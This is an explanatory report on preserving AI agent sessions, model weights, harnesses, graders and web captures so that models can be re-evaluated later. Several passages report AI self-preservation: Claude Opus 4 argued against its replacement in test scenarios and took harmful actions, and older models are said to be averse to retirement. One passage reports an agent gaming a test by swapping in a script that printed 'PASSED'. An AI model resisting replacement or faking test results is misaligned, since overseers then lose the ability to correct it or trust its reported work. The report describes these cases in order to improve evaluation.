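The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does change. The programs that carry out each operation on the chip, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. A large batch has enough requests to keep every core busy, so a single core can do a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The answer to one user's request therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

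Usually the effect is too small to change a word. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ because the model builds on what it has already written. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a coding session that lasts hours, a difference like this could change which file the agent opens first.

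Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Routing can amplify rounding differences, because when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one receives the token and therefore which weights are used. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so other users' tokens can displace a request's tokens from an expert. In the Feynman test, however, all 1,000 answers were identical once the lab had fixed the order of addition, so routing added no randomness of its own.

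New hardware can also change a model's output. Chips have different built-in instructions for multiplying matrices, and each instruction may add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a calculation that always repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another chip or software version. An evaluator who runs a 2026 model on 2030 chips should expect the text to differ sometimes, even if she carefully controls the server's load.

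### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so each adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case is attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The usual kernels split a long text into as many pieces as will keep the chip busy, but the lab's version uses pieces of a fixed size. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal.

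Other engineers soon adopted the method, and two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials in normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang's developers reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

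The slowdown from deterministic inference varies widely with conditions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput falls by 56% when a single request that needs determinism joins a batch of ordinary ones, because the whole batch then has to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) measures individual operations and reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication can be up to 36 times slower. Its alternative is to pad batches to a fixed shape, which works because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape.

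In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels. Their system fixes only the few values that determine which kernel the software chooses. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

Those existing modes may also be less reliable than LMSYS's results suggest. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced mismatched scores in tests that varied the batch size and the way the server divides and reuses earlier text. This is compatible with LMSYS's results, since scores can differ slightly without changing the generated text. *Vosti* also proposes a strict definition, under which a system is deterministic if it always gives identical scores for the same model, prompt,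 sampling state and deployment configuration. Even a system that meets this standard may give different output on the next generation of chips, because that would be a different configuration.

The loss of speed matters little for an archive. At 60% slower, the $8,000 week would cost about $13,000. The bigger problem is that the original session probably ran on an ordinary server under a load that nobody recorded. A deterministic rerun will give the same text every time, but it may not reproduce what the original agent wrote. Until that changes, evaluators have to run the old model several times and compare the range of results.

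Deterministic serving may become more common, because developers have their own reasons to want it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts. If the software that generates the attempts computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them, training can collapse, as both Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues found. According to *Vosti*, the Chinese company DeepSeek already builds batch-invariant kernels into the training stack of its V4 model. If companies also serve their internal agents deterministically, more future archived sessions will be exactly repeatable, at least on the original hardware.

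### What developers promise to keep

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. This covers some unreleased models that work on AI development. But Anthropic didn't define "significant", so a checkpoint that one team used for a week might not qualify. It also didn't promise that anyone outside the company could use the preserved models, or that it would act on the preferences the models express in interviews.

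Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, adds an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also states that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3 than its commitment required. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the Claude app can still talk to it and developers can request access for their programs. In its retirement interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, but did not promise to do the same for later models.

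Between February and August 2026, Anthropic retired six more models, and requests to them now fail. One of these, Opus 4.1, had been available for exactly a year. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice and says it hopes to make past models public again "at some point". Opus 4.5, the older model in Anthropic's comparison of next research steps, is due to retire on January 22, 2027. After that, outsiders will no longer be able to test it on similar decisions through Anthropic, although Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

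OpenAI's intentions are less clear. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, according to LatestLY. His remark concerned only that model and was not a policy. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer named Lify asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models. In October 2026, a supporter of GPT-4o was still asking for such a policy, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to release the model's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods.

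Retirements have continued. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that the shutdown included versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). These customers can keep their data, but they can't store the models, because the weights never left OpenAI. OpenAI is due to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from its API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

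Google publishes shutdown dates for its hosted Gemini models, but a shutdown date doesn't show what happens to the files. Google also releases a separate model family, Gemma, as open weights. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it even if the developer later takes it down. The archivist still has to make her own copy and record its exact version, since a developer can replace files under the same name. For sessions that ran on open models, an outside archive can hold everything in the deposit except anything a hosting company added.

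### Arguments for preservation, and against it

The research case is the least controversial, and even Haggstrom, who opposes Anthropic's commitment in its original form, accepts it.

Anthropic also hopes that preservation will make its models safer. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical way to object. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist replacement. Haggstrom considers this misguided and argues that a company that has to adjust its policies to avoid provoking an AI should never have deployed that AI.

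In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself. Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. The drop in reported aversion is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic regards training models to view such events more positively as part of the solution. Such training could lower the reported aversion whether or not it damaged the models.

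In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively offer the most detailed welfare proposal. They think some AI systems may have, or may come to have, interests that matter morally. They recommend storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current systems, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. Storage would also let developers restrict a potentially dangerous AI now and compensate it later.

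Ideally, Bostrom and Shulman would keep the complete state of every running copy at every step, but they expect this to be too expensive. Their next choice is to keep the state of each copy when it stops. Failing that, they would keep enough to reconstruct that final state exactly, including the training data, random seeds and users' keystrokes, or at least enough to make a very close replica. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the cost of running the AI might be reasonable. For the trillion-parameter model above, that would be $420 a year, enough for 17 archive copies of the weights.

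A language model's state partway through a session depends on its weights and the text so far. Anyone with the archived weights and a complete transcript, including any hidden reasoning, can therefore recompute that state, apart from rounding differences.

Some advocates of AI welfare object that keeping only the weights preserves the wrong thing. If an AI system has interests, they may belong to an instance, meaning the model as it exists in one particular conversation, and the weights don't record that conversation. These advocates want companies to save conversations too, each with a pointer to its model. *Model weight preservation* supports the objection with the analogy of a woman who learns that, after her death, scientists will use her DNA to create people who lead happy lives. She wouldn't expect to survive as one of them. But the essay also expresses doubt about saving chats, because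 far more of a model's psychology is in its weights than in any conversation. It concludes that preservation is valuable mainly as a precedent for taking the interests of AI systems seriously.

Re-evaluation doesn't depend on who is right about this. An archive of development sessions would preserve some instances as a by-product, but keeping 2,000 sessions out of a million is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks every instance matters.

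Haggstrom's main objection is that stored weights can be dangerous. Suppose a company releases a model and later discovers that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. If the company shuts the model down but keeps the weights, outsiders might steal them, or an AI might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not keep its promise in such a case, and that if the case is plausible enough, Anthropic should not have made the promise. One of his readers suggested keeping the weights offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study how the danger arose, and deleting them after a fixed period. *Model weight preservation* calls Haggstrom's concern "fairly compelling" and adds that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. Anthropic's promise partly fits this description, since it has an exception for extreme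 cases.

While a model is in service, an offline copy adds little to the risk of theft, because the weights are already on many servers with network connections. It adds more risk after the model is retired, when the company could otherwise have deleted the last copy. The company can reduce this risk by encrypting the archive and dividing the key among several people. Destroying the key then makes every archived copy permanently unreadable, which lets the company delete them all at once but also means that it could lose the model by accidentally losing the key.

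### Proving that a file still exists

Outsiders can't easily check that the company is keeping its promise to store the weights for decades, but a hash lets them check part of it. When the company deposits the weights, it publishes a fingerprint of them, computed with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. An auditor who later gains access to the file can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the file is unchanged. But repeating the fingerprint doesn't prove that the company still has the file, because it could have deleted the 2 TB of weights and kept only the fingerprint.

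A proof of retention uses random challenges to show that a company still has the weights file. In a simple version, the company encrypts the file and cuts it into two million blocks of 1 MB. It hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that hash. Every month an outsider picks 500 blocks at random. The company has to return them, with the 21 or so hashes that link each block to the published hash. It can't discard the rest of the file because it doesn't know which blocks the outsider will pick next.

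If 1% of the blocks were missing, the chance that all 500 picks would miss them would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Smaller losses could go unnoticed for longer, so the company also stores redundant data that it can use to rebuild a few missing blocks. The encryption prevents the outsider from learning anything useful about the model. More advanced methods replace the blocks with a short mathematical proof.

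All this proves only that the company holds the file it registered. That file could contain only zeros, or an earlier and weaker version of the model. To confirm that the public service runs the registered file, someone independent has to be present at deployment, such as an auditor who computes the fingerprint of the weights on the production servers.

If nobody did that at the time, the only remaining evidence is the model's behavior. An evaluator can run the archived model on old prompts and check how much probability it assigns to the answers the public service gave. An unrelated model would probably fail this test, but a slightly retrained version of the right model might pass, because the evaluator must allow for small differences caused by batching and hardware. Deterministic serving would make the test much stricter, since the right model would match the old outputs bit for bit on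 the same hardware and software. Xin and colleagues include this kind of verification among the uses of batch invariance.

The fingerprint should also cover everything else in the deposit. Otherwise a company could confirm for thirty years that it still has the right weights without noticing that the tokenizer needed to run them is missing.

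## Freezing the harness and its grader

A model's weights stay the same until its developer replaces them, but popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to research cited in Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). Liu and Han recorded the exact version of Claude Code used in their own experiments, and it ranged from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. An archive that lists the harness only as "Claude Code 2.1" could be referring to any of these releases, so it does not identify the software that ran.

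### Saving each part

The prompts and tool descriptions are plain text, but a harness assembles them as it runs, adding the date, the working directory, the user's settings and so on. The archivist should therefore save both the templates and every request exactly as the harness sent it to the model. These texts can be long. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The saved requests also show what a harness leaves out. None of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested sends sampling settings, so the provider's defaults apply, and only the provider can record them.

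The loop is the code that calls the model, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. Saving the source code at a known commit preserves the loop's rules for retrying failed calls or handling a cut-off response. With a closed-source product, an outsider can save only the installed program and has to turn off automatic updates. Some harnesses also download components after installation. OpenCode, an open-source harness, fetches the program behind its search tools the first time an agent needs it. The download fails without a network connection, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance.

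Long sessions can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode then condense the earlier part of the conversation, while mini-SWE-agent stops. In one run with a Qwen model, mini-SWE-agent stopped for this reason in 11 of its 45 attempts at a set of hard tasks. The archive needs to include the length at which condensing starts, the instructions for writing any summary, and the exact version of the model that writes it.

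Limits on steps, tokens and time are easy to record, but a model can do less within the same time limit on a slower server. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78 of 642 runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit. If rerunning an old model in a deterministic mode made it take 60% longer to write the same text, it would write only as much in 50 minutes as it originally did in 31. It is better to record the original speed too, so that the evaluator can adjust the limit.

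For the execution environment, the archivist saves a container image, which holds the operating system, libraries and files that a program needs. She should identify the image by its hash, because a label such as "latest" may point to a different image next month. A list of package versions is not enough, since installers fetch the packages from servers that eventually close. When Dan and colleagues installed newer harnesses in their benchmark's old images, OpenCode's installer failed on the ones that used Debian 11, a version of Linux whose package sources had reached the end of their life. A successor may well come with its own harness, so it is worth keeping the package files and checking that a few common harnesses install.

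A container still depends on the host machine's kernel, graphics drivers, processors and memory. One testing tool in SWE-Bench Pro chose its number of workers automatically, started up to 128 of them for small test files and crashed without running any tests. The archive should therefore record the machine's specifications. It should also record the date and time, because certificates expire and some programs behave differently after a certain date.

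The data has to be as the agent found it. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web agent, notes that changes left over from one run can affect the next in WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted copies of websites. Each attempt should start from the same snapshot. Credentials, like the redacted secrets in the sample, need working stand-ins. WebArena can publish the username and password for its demonstration server because they give no access to anything outside the container.

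The grading code includes the hidden tests, the expected answers, the program that reads the test results, and the prompt and exact version of any grading model. It should run in a separate, clean container. Dan and colleagues found that when tests ran in the agent's own container, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their new procedure transfers only the agent's edits, as a patch, to an unused copy of the image and runs the tests there. An archive should also keep the agent's final container, because the patch doesn't contain evidence of this kind of cheating.

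### An example manifest

A manifest is a short file that lists the parts of an archived sample, with a hash for each. The one below is for the invented training-bug session, with shortened hashes.

```yaml
sample: 2026-04-17-0832
selection:
  stratum: unflagged
  sessions_in_stratum: 995000
  sessions_saved: 1500
  project: p-0147
model:
  weights: sha256:9f2c...
  inference_stack: sha256:41be...
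  sampling: {temperature: 1.0, source: provider default}
harness:
  code: git:7d03e1a
  requests_as_sent: sha256:c85a...
  tool_definitions: sha256:0e97...
  trimming: {starts_at_tokens: 160000, summary_prompt: sha256:d310...}
  limits: {steps: 200, minutes: 120, output_tokens_per_call: 32000}
environment:
  image: sha256:b6d4...
  package_files: sha256:77a9...
  repository: git:52ac9f0
  data_and_logs: sha256:e21b...
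  web_record: sha256:30fd...
  clock: 2026-04-17T08:32:00Z
  machine: {processors: 16, memory_gb: 64}
  credentials: {bug_tracker: stub, data_store: stub}
outputs:
  transcript: sha256:a4c8...
  patch: sha256:18e6...
  final_container: sha256:f590...
grades:
  - {grader: sha256:63b1..., date: 2026-04-17, result: pass}
  - {grader: sha256:8ac2..., date: 2026-11-02, result: pass,
     reason: "old grader never restarted training"}
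```

The two entries under "grades" come from the original grader, which ran only the repository's tests, and a repaired grader, which also restarts training and checks where the data resumes. The second entry does not overwrite the first.

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, proposes that leaderboards require some of the same information: the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. Hashes matter because version numbers are easy to confuse. For example, the software company ServiceNow publishes WebArena-Verified, a repaired edition of WebArena. Its package page (*WebArena-Verified*, 2026) offers version 1.2.3, the sample result in ServiceNow's guide (*WebArena-Verified*) gives 2.0.0, and the AI Alliance's registry entry (*WebArena Verified*) lists 1.0.0. These numbers may refer to different things, but a reader in 2030 would have to guess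 what each one refers to. ServiceNow's result files avoid the problem by including checksums for the grading code and the tasks.

### How much a different harness changes the score

Some published score differences between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as many input tokens.

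Many of these figures come from single runs, which makes it hard to tell a harness effect from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test in which changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 percentage points. But rerunning a Claude Sonnet model with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result when run in a year-old release of Claude Code. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which scores did not improve significantly but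 token use nearly doubled.

There were exceptions, though. With one Qwen model and a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. This was probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. Scores varied across harnesses by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third, Inkling.

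Most harness updates probably won't affect a comparison much, but an archivist can't know in advance which ones will. The length limit did little harm until someone combined OpenCode with a model that wrote very long responses. A successor model could have the same problem with an old harness that suited the original model, and the evaluator would need the saved limits and transcripts to notice. Separating the harness's contribution from the model's is part of the comparison itself.

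### METR's change of tasks and software

METR's time horizon is an estimate of the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the software behind this estimate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

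The estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131.

METR could separate the two changes for a few models by running them on both sets of tasks in both systems. These are its estimates for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

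| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it in both systems. The margins of error are wide, but across individual tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly higher in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the new software.

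This check was possible only because METR still had both systems and access to the models. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been close to the state of the art. Two of the new estimates come from runs of the new tasks that METR completed in Vivaria before the models were withdrawn. The long-term trend still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

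The code that turns results into estimates needs a version number too. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that correcting a statistical mistake in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR had kept the results for each task, so it didn't have to run any agents again. Such records also let other people try a different analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the estimates for 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

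The suite will probably have to change again, because METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to the same page, METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. An archive of these runs would need to include the choice of harness and any score that a reviewer changed.

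### How graders go wrong

Developers retire model graders, just as they retire the models being graded. If a company graded last year's sessions with a model that is no longer available, it can't grade this year's in the same way. It should therefore run the old and new graders on the same saved outputs while both are available. Suppose they grade 400 outputs, and the old grader passes 240 of them and the new one 220. If the new grader later passes 58% of a successor model's outputs, the company should compare that with 55%, not 60%. An open-weight grader avoids the problem, since the archivist can store its weights with everything else. The same precautions apply to models that play other parts in a test, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which played the customer in the *Double Measurement Confound* experiment.

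String matching, which compares an answer's text with the expected text, doesn't depend on a model but is often too strict or too lax. An exact match rejects "Jan" when the answer key has "January". A search for the right words can accept an answer that also contains wrong ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of failures across five benchmarks and estimates that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In WebArena, the grader had rejected acceptable work in 5 of the 23 failures checked. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 failures were due to tasks that had broken for reasons such as search engines closing.

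Graders can also be too generous. *Veritas* (2026) describes a check of the grading programs for 82 tasks. One grader, for a task about finding genes whose activity differs between samples, didn't penalise an agent for listing wrong genes as well as the right ones. The researchers tested 70 suspected faults by running the graders and confirmed 36. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the benchmark's reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. An archivist should save a reference solution with each grader, along with the full-marks result it produced, so that a later evaluator can tell a faulty grader from a badly restored environment.

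Sometimes the task itself is at fault. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main problem was that the hidden tests required something the instructions didn't mention. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". Other faults appeared only when agents worked thoroughly. The old grader couldn't apply its tests if an agent had correctly updated a certain shared file, and Claude Opus 5 and another strong model, GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs between them as a result.

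### Two audits of web benchmarks

The repair of WebArena shows what fixing a grader can involve. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match their tasks. It also replaced the search for matching words with a comparison that recognises dates, amounts and other types of data. For tasks that change something, such as a shop order, the grader now checks the website's own records. Agents have to give their answers in a fixed format and state whether they were retrieving information, changing something or only navigating. Under the old rules, an agent could pass a retrieval task by opening the right page without reporting what was on it.

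These changes reduced false negatives by a modest amount, about 11%, for the one agent that the team tested. Other agents could gain more or less depending on how they word their answers. The paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's current release of the repaired benchmark has 258 under the same name, so a score on "WebArena Verified Hard" means little without a version number.

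A different problem with WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, is that each company has run it in its own way. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check every task and found 11 shortcomings in how the tasks are worded and how companies run them. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now past. Some teams move the dates forward, but later dates can be harder to reach in a website's calendar. About 15% of the tasks, such as finding the world record for the men's 100 metres, barely need a web agent. Others are ambiguous, such as those that say to "book" a hotel but often mean only finding one.

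Differences in how teams run the tests add to the confusion. The makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The developer Skyvern changed a task that asked for a five-star recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars. Some teams count a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, as a failure, but most don't report how they treat it. Some rely on automatic graders, which disagree with human judges in 20% to 40% of cases, according to earlier research that the audit cites.

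Akkil and colleagues replaced the WebVoyager benchmark with 535 clearer tasks, in which a script sets each date a fixed number of days ahead. Two human judges agreed on 95.9% of the results. OpenAI's web agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the new tasks are harder on average and require the agent to use a particular website, and because OpenAI had removed an unknown number of the old tasks. Someone with OpenAI's saved runs and its list of excluded tasks could work out how much each difference contributed.

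### Keeping a flawed grader or repairing it

Keeping a flawed grader means that old and new scores come from the same test. It also avoids repairs, which involve judgement and may differ between teams. The Surfer 2 team, for example, made its own corrections to 71 WebArena tasks, separately from ServiceNow's audit. But a grader's mistakes don't affect every model equally. If a grader rejects every solution, right or wrong, on 10% of tasks, a model that really solves 50% of the tasks, spread evenly, will score 45%. One that solves 95% will score 85.5%, so the real difference of 45 points shrinks to 40.5.

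An archivist can store the raw outputs, keep both the original and the repaired grader, and run both on every model's outputs, including the old model's. The original grader's scores can be compared with published results, while the repaired grader's scores give a better estimate of what each model can do. If only one set of scores shows that a successor has improved, the evaluator can examine the tasks that the two graders scored differently.

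Re-scoring has to include successes as well as failures. For Browser Use's reported score of 89%, people checked only the results that the automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, so their corrections could raise the score but never lower it. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) is more careful, keeping the original score and recording the rule and evidence behind each correction, but it also corrects only false negatives. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, has a good system for storing repairs. It keeps the original files read-only, stores each repair as a separate version on top of them, and records who changed what and when in a log that nobody can overwrite.

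Re-scoring an old run depends on saving enough of its output. ServiceNow's grader needs only the agent's answer and a record of the browser's network traffic, so it can re-score a run without restarting the websites. Human-style review needs more, including screenshots. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, withholding screenshots from two AI judges reduced the number of wrongly rejected runs they found from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

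Even complete outputs aren't always enough to re-score an agent, because some repairs change the task's instructions. Of the 391 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired and kept, 224 needed changes only to the tests or other grading files, so a saved patch is enough to re-score them. For the other 167, the team changed the instructions. An old agent that reported "Sample.app" was following the original instructions, and only a new run can show what it would have done with the corrected ones.

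## Recording what an agent saw on the web

A container image can preserve everything on an agent's machine, but the web pages that the agent read were on other people's servers. The only dependable way to keep them is to record them during the session. For the training bug, the archivist needs the search results and the three pages as the agent received them, because repeating the query or revisiting the addresses may return something different.

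### From a query to an answer

The agent first writes a query, such as "data loader repeats examples after checkpoint restart". A search service looks this up in its index, a constantly updated copy of the pages it has visited. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs a separate search system with its own index data in each region that offers web search, and never passes queries between regions. So the same query sent at the same moment from Ohio and Oregon could return different results. OpenAI lets developers choose between live web access and a mode that uses only cached or indexed pages.

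The service then ranks the matching pages by a formula that its owner can change at any time. The order can also depend on the user. Google can tailor results to a user's latitude and longitude, and Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* describes settings for city, region, country and time zone. Some search engines also use a person's earlier searches.

At this stage the model usually receives a snippet or a few passages from each page, and the provider's settings affect how much. OpenAI offers low, medium and high settings for the amount of search material, and a separate setting that lifts the usual cap on returned text for long research runs. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes a short program to filter the results and receives only the program's output. The model can therefore receive different text in two runs even when the search service returns identical results.

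Opening a page adds more variation, because an address may redirect different visitors to different places. *You Call This Archaeology?* (Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues, 2023) compared the security headers of popular sites on live visits with those in copies that the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, had saved within about a day. Security headers are instructions that a site sends to the browser with each page. On visits from the United States, the headers differed on 512 sites, and on 283 of these the live visit and the archived copy had ended at different addresses. On visits from Germany, the addresses differed on 344 of the sites with differing headers, partly because some sites send visitors to a national version.

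A site may ask the visitor to log in, or test whether the visitor is human. Many pages use scripts to load part of their content after the first response, so a harness that downloads only that response might get the title of a bug-tracker thread without the replies. The harness then converts the page to text and may cut it off at a fixed length. By the time anyone repeats the visit, the owner may have edited or deleted the page.

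### How quickly pages disappear or change

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) examines link rot, the gradual failure of web addresses. The Internet Archive looked up 5.4 million addresses from a 2024 Pew Research Center study in the Wayback Machine, its public collection of old pages. About 26% of the addresses no longer worked, made up of 16% with a copy in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one. Another 18% still worked but had no copy, so those pages would be lost if their owners took them down.

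If the agent's three pages were typical of this sample and independent of one another, the chance that all three would still be available somewhere would be 0.9³, or about 73%. This estimate may be too high, because much of the sample came from Common Crawl, a public crawl of the web whose recent data the Wayback Machine has since taken in. The sample therefore favours pages that the Wayback Machine was bound to have. Older pages are less likely to be available. In the general part of the sample, 38% of the pages from 2013 were dead ten years later, and the Wayback Machine had copies of fewer than two fifths of those.

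Other samples give different rates. The Internet Archive found that 40% of some 88,000 outside links in *New York Times* pages from 2013 were dead. A study it contributed to found that about 65% of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021 had stopped working by 2023. Most of the dead addresses had failed within a few years, so an archivist who waits a year to save pages has already lost many.

Pages that change but keep the same address are harder to count. The Internet Archive's analysis relied on the status code, the number a server returns to report success or failure, so a completely rewritten page would count as working. Brewster Kahle, the organisation's founder, has put the average life of a web page at 40 to 100 days. That is hard to reconcile with 62% of pages from 2013 still working a decade later, unless a page's life also ends when its content changes.

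Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues visited 20,000 popular sites every day for 15 days in spring 2023. Nearly 6% of the sites that used a Content Security Policy, a header that can restrict which scripts a page may run, changed it in that time. For the other headers they measured, the figure was below 2%. These rates don't show how often the text of a page changes. For the training bug, the only edit that matters is the one that adds the fault to the documentation, and the maintainers could make it the day after the session.

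### Ways to capture a page

| Capture | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text passed to the model | The exact words the model could read | Layout, images and whatever the harness cut |
| Screenshot | The page's appearance, including charts | Links, hidden text and anything outside the picture |
| Page structure | Text, links, buttons and form fields after the scripts have run | The server's original response, and any later changes to the page |
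| WARC or HAR file | The requests and responses, with headers and times | What the scripts did with the responses |
| Web Execution Bundle | A HAR file, a final screenshot and a log of the page's behavior | Activity outside the page, such as scripts that run in the background |

The text passed to the model is the most important capture because it is the evidence the agent acted on. It is also usually the smallest capture. But an evaluator can't reconstruct the original page from it. If the harness removed a table from a documentation page, a later evaluator can't tell from the text alone whether a better harness would have shown the agent the answer.

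A screenshot is essential if the agent worked from images, and useful to a person reviewing the session. The page structure, or DOM, is the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML and that scripts then modify. Saving it preserves the links and buttons, but a saved button may do nothing because the script or server it needs is missing.

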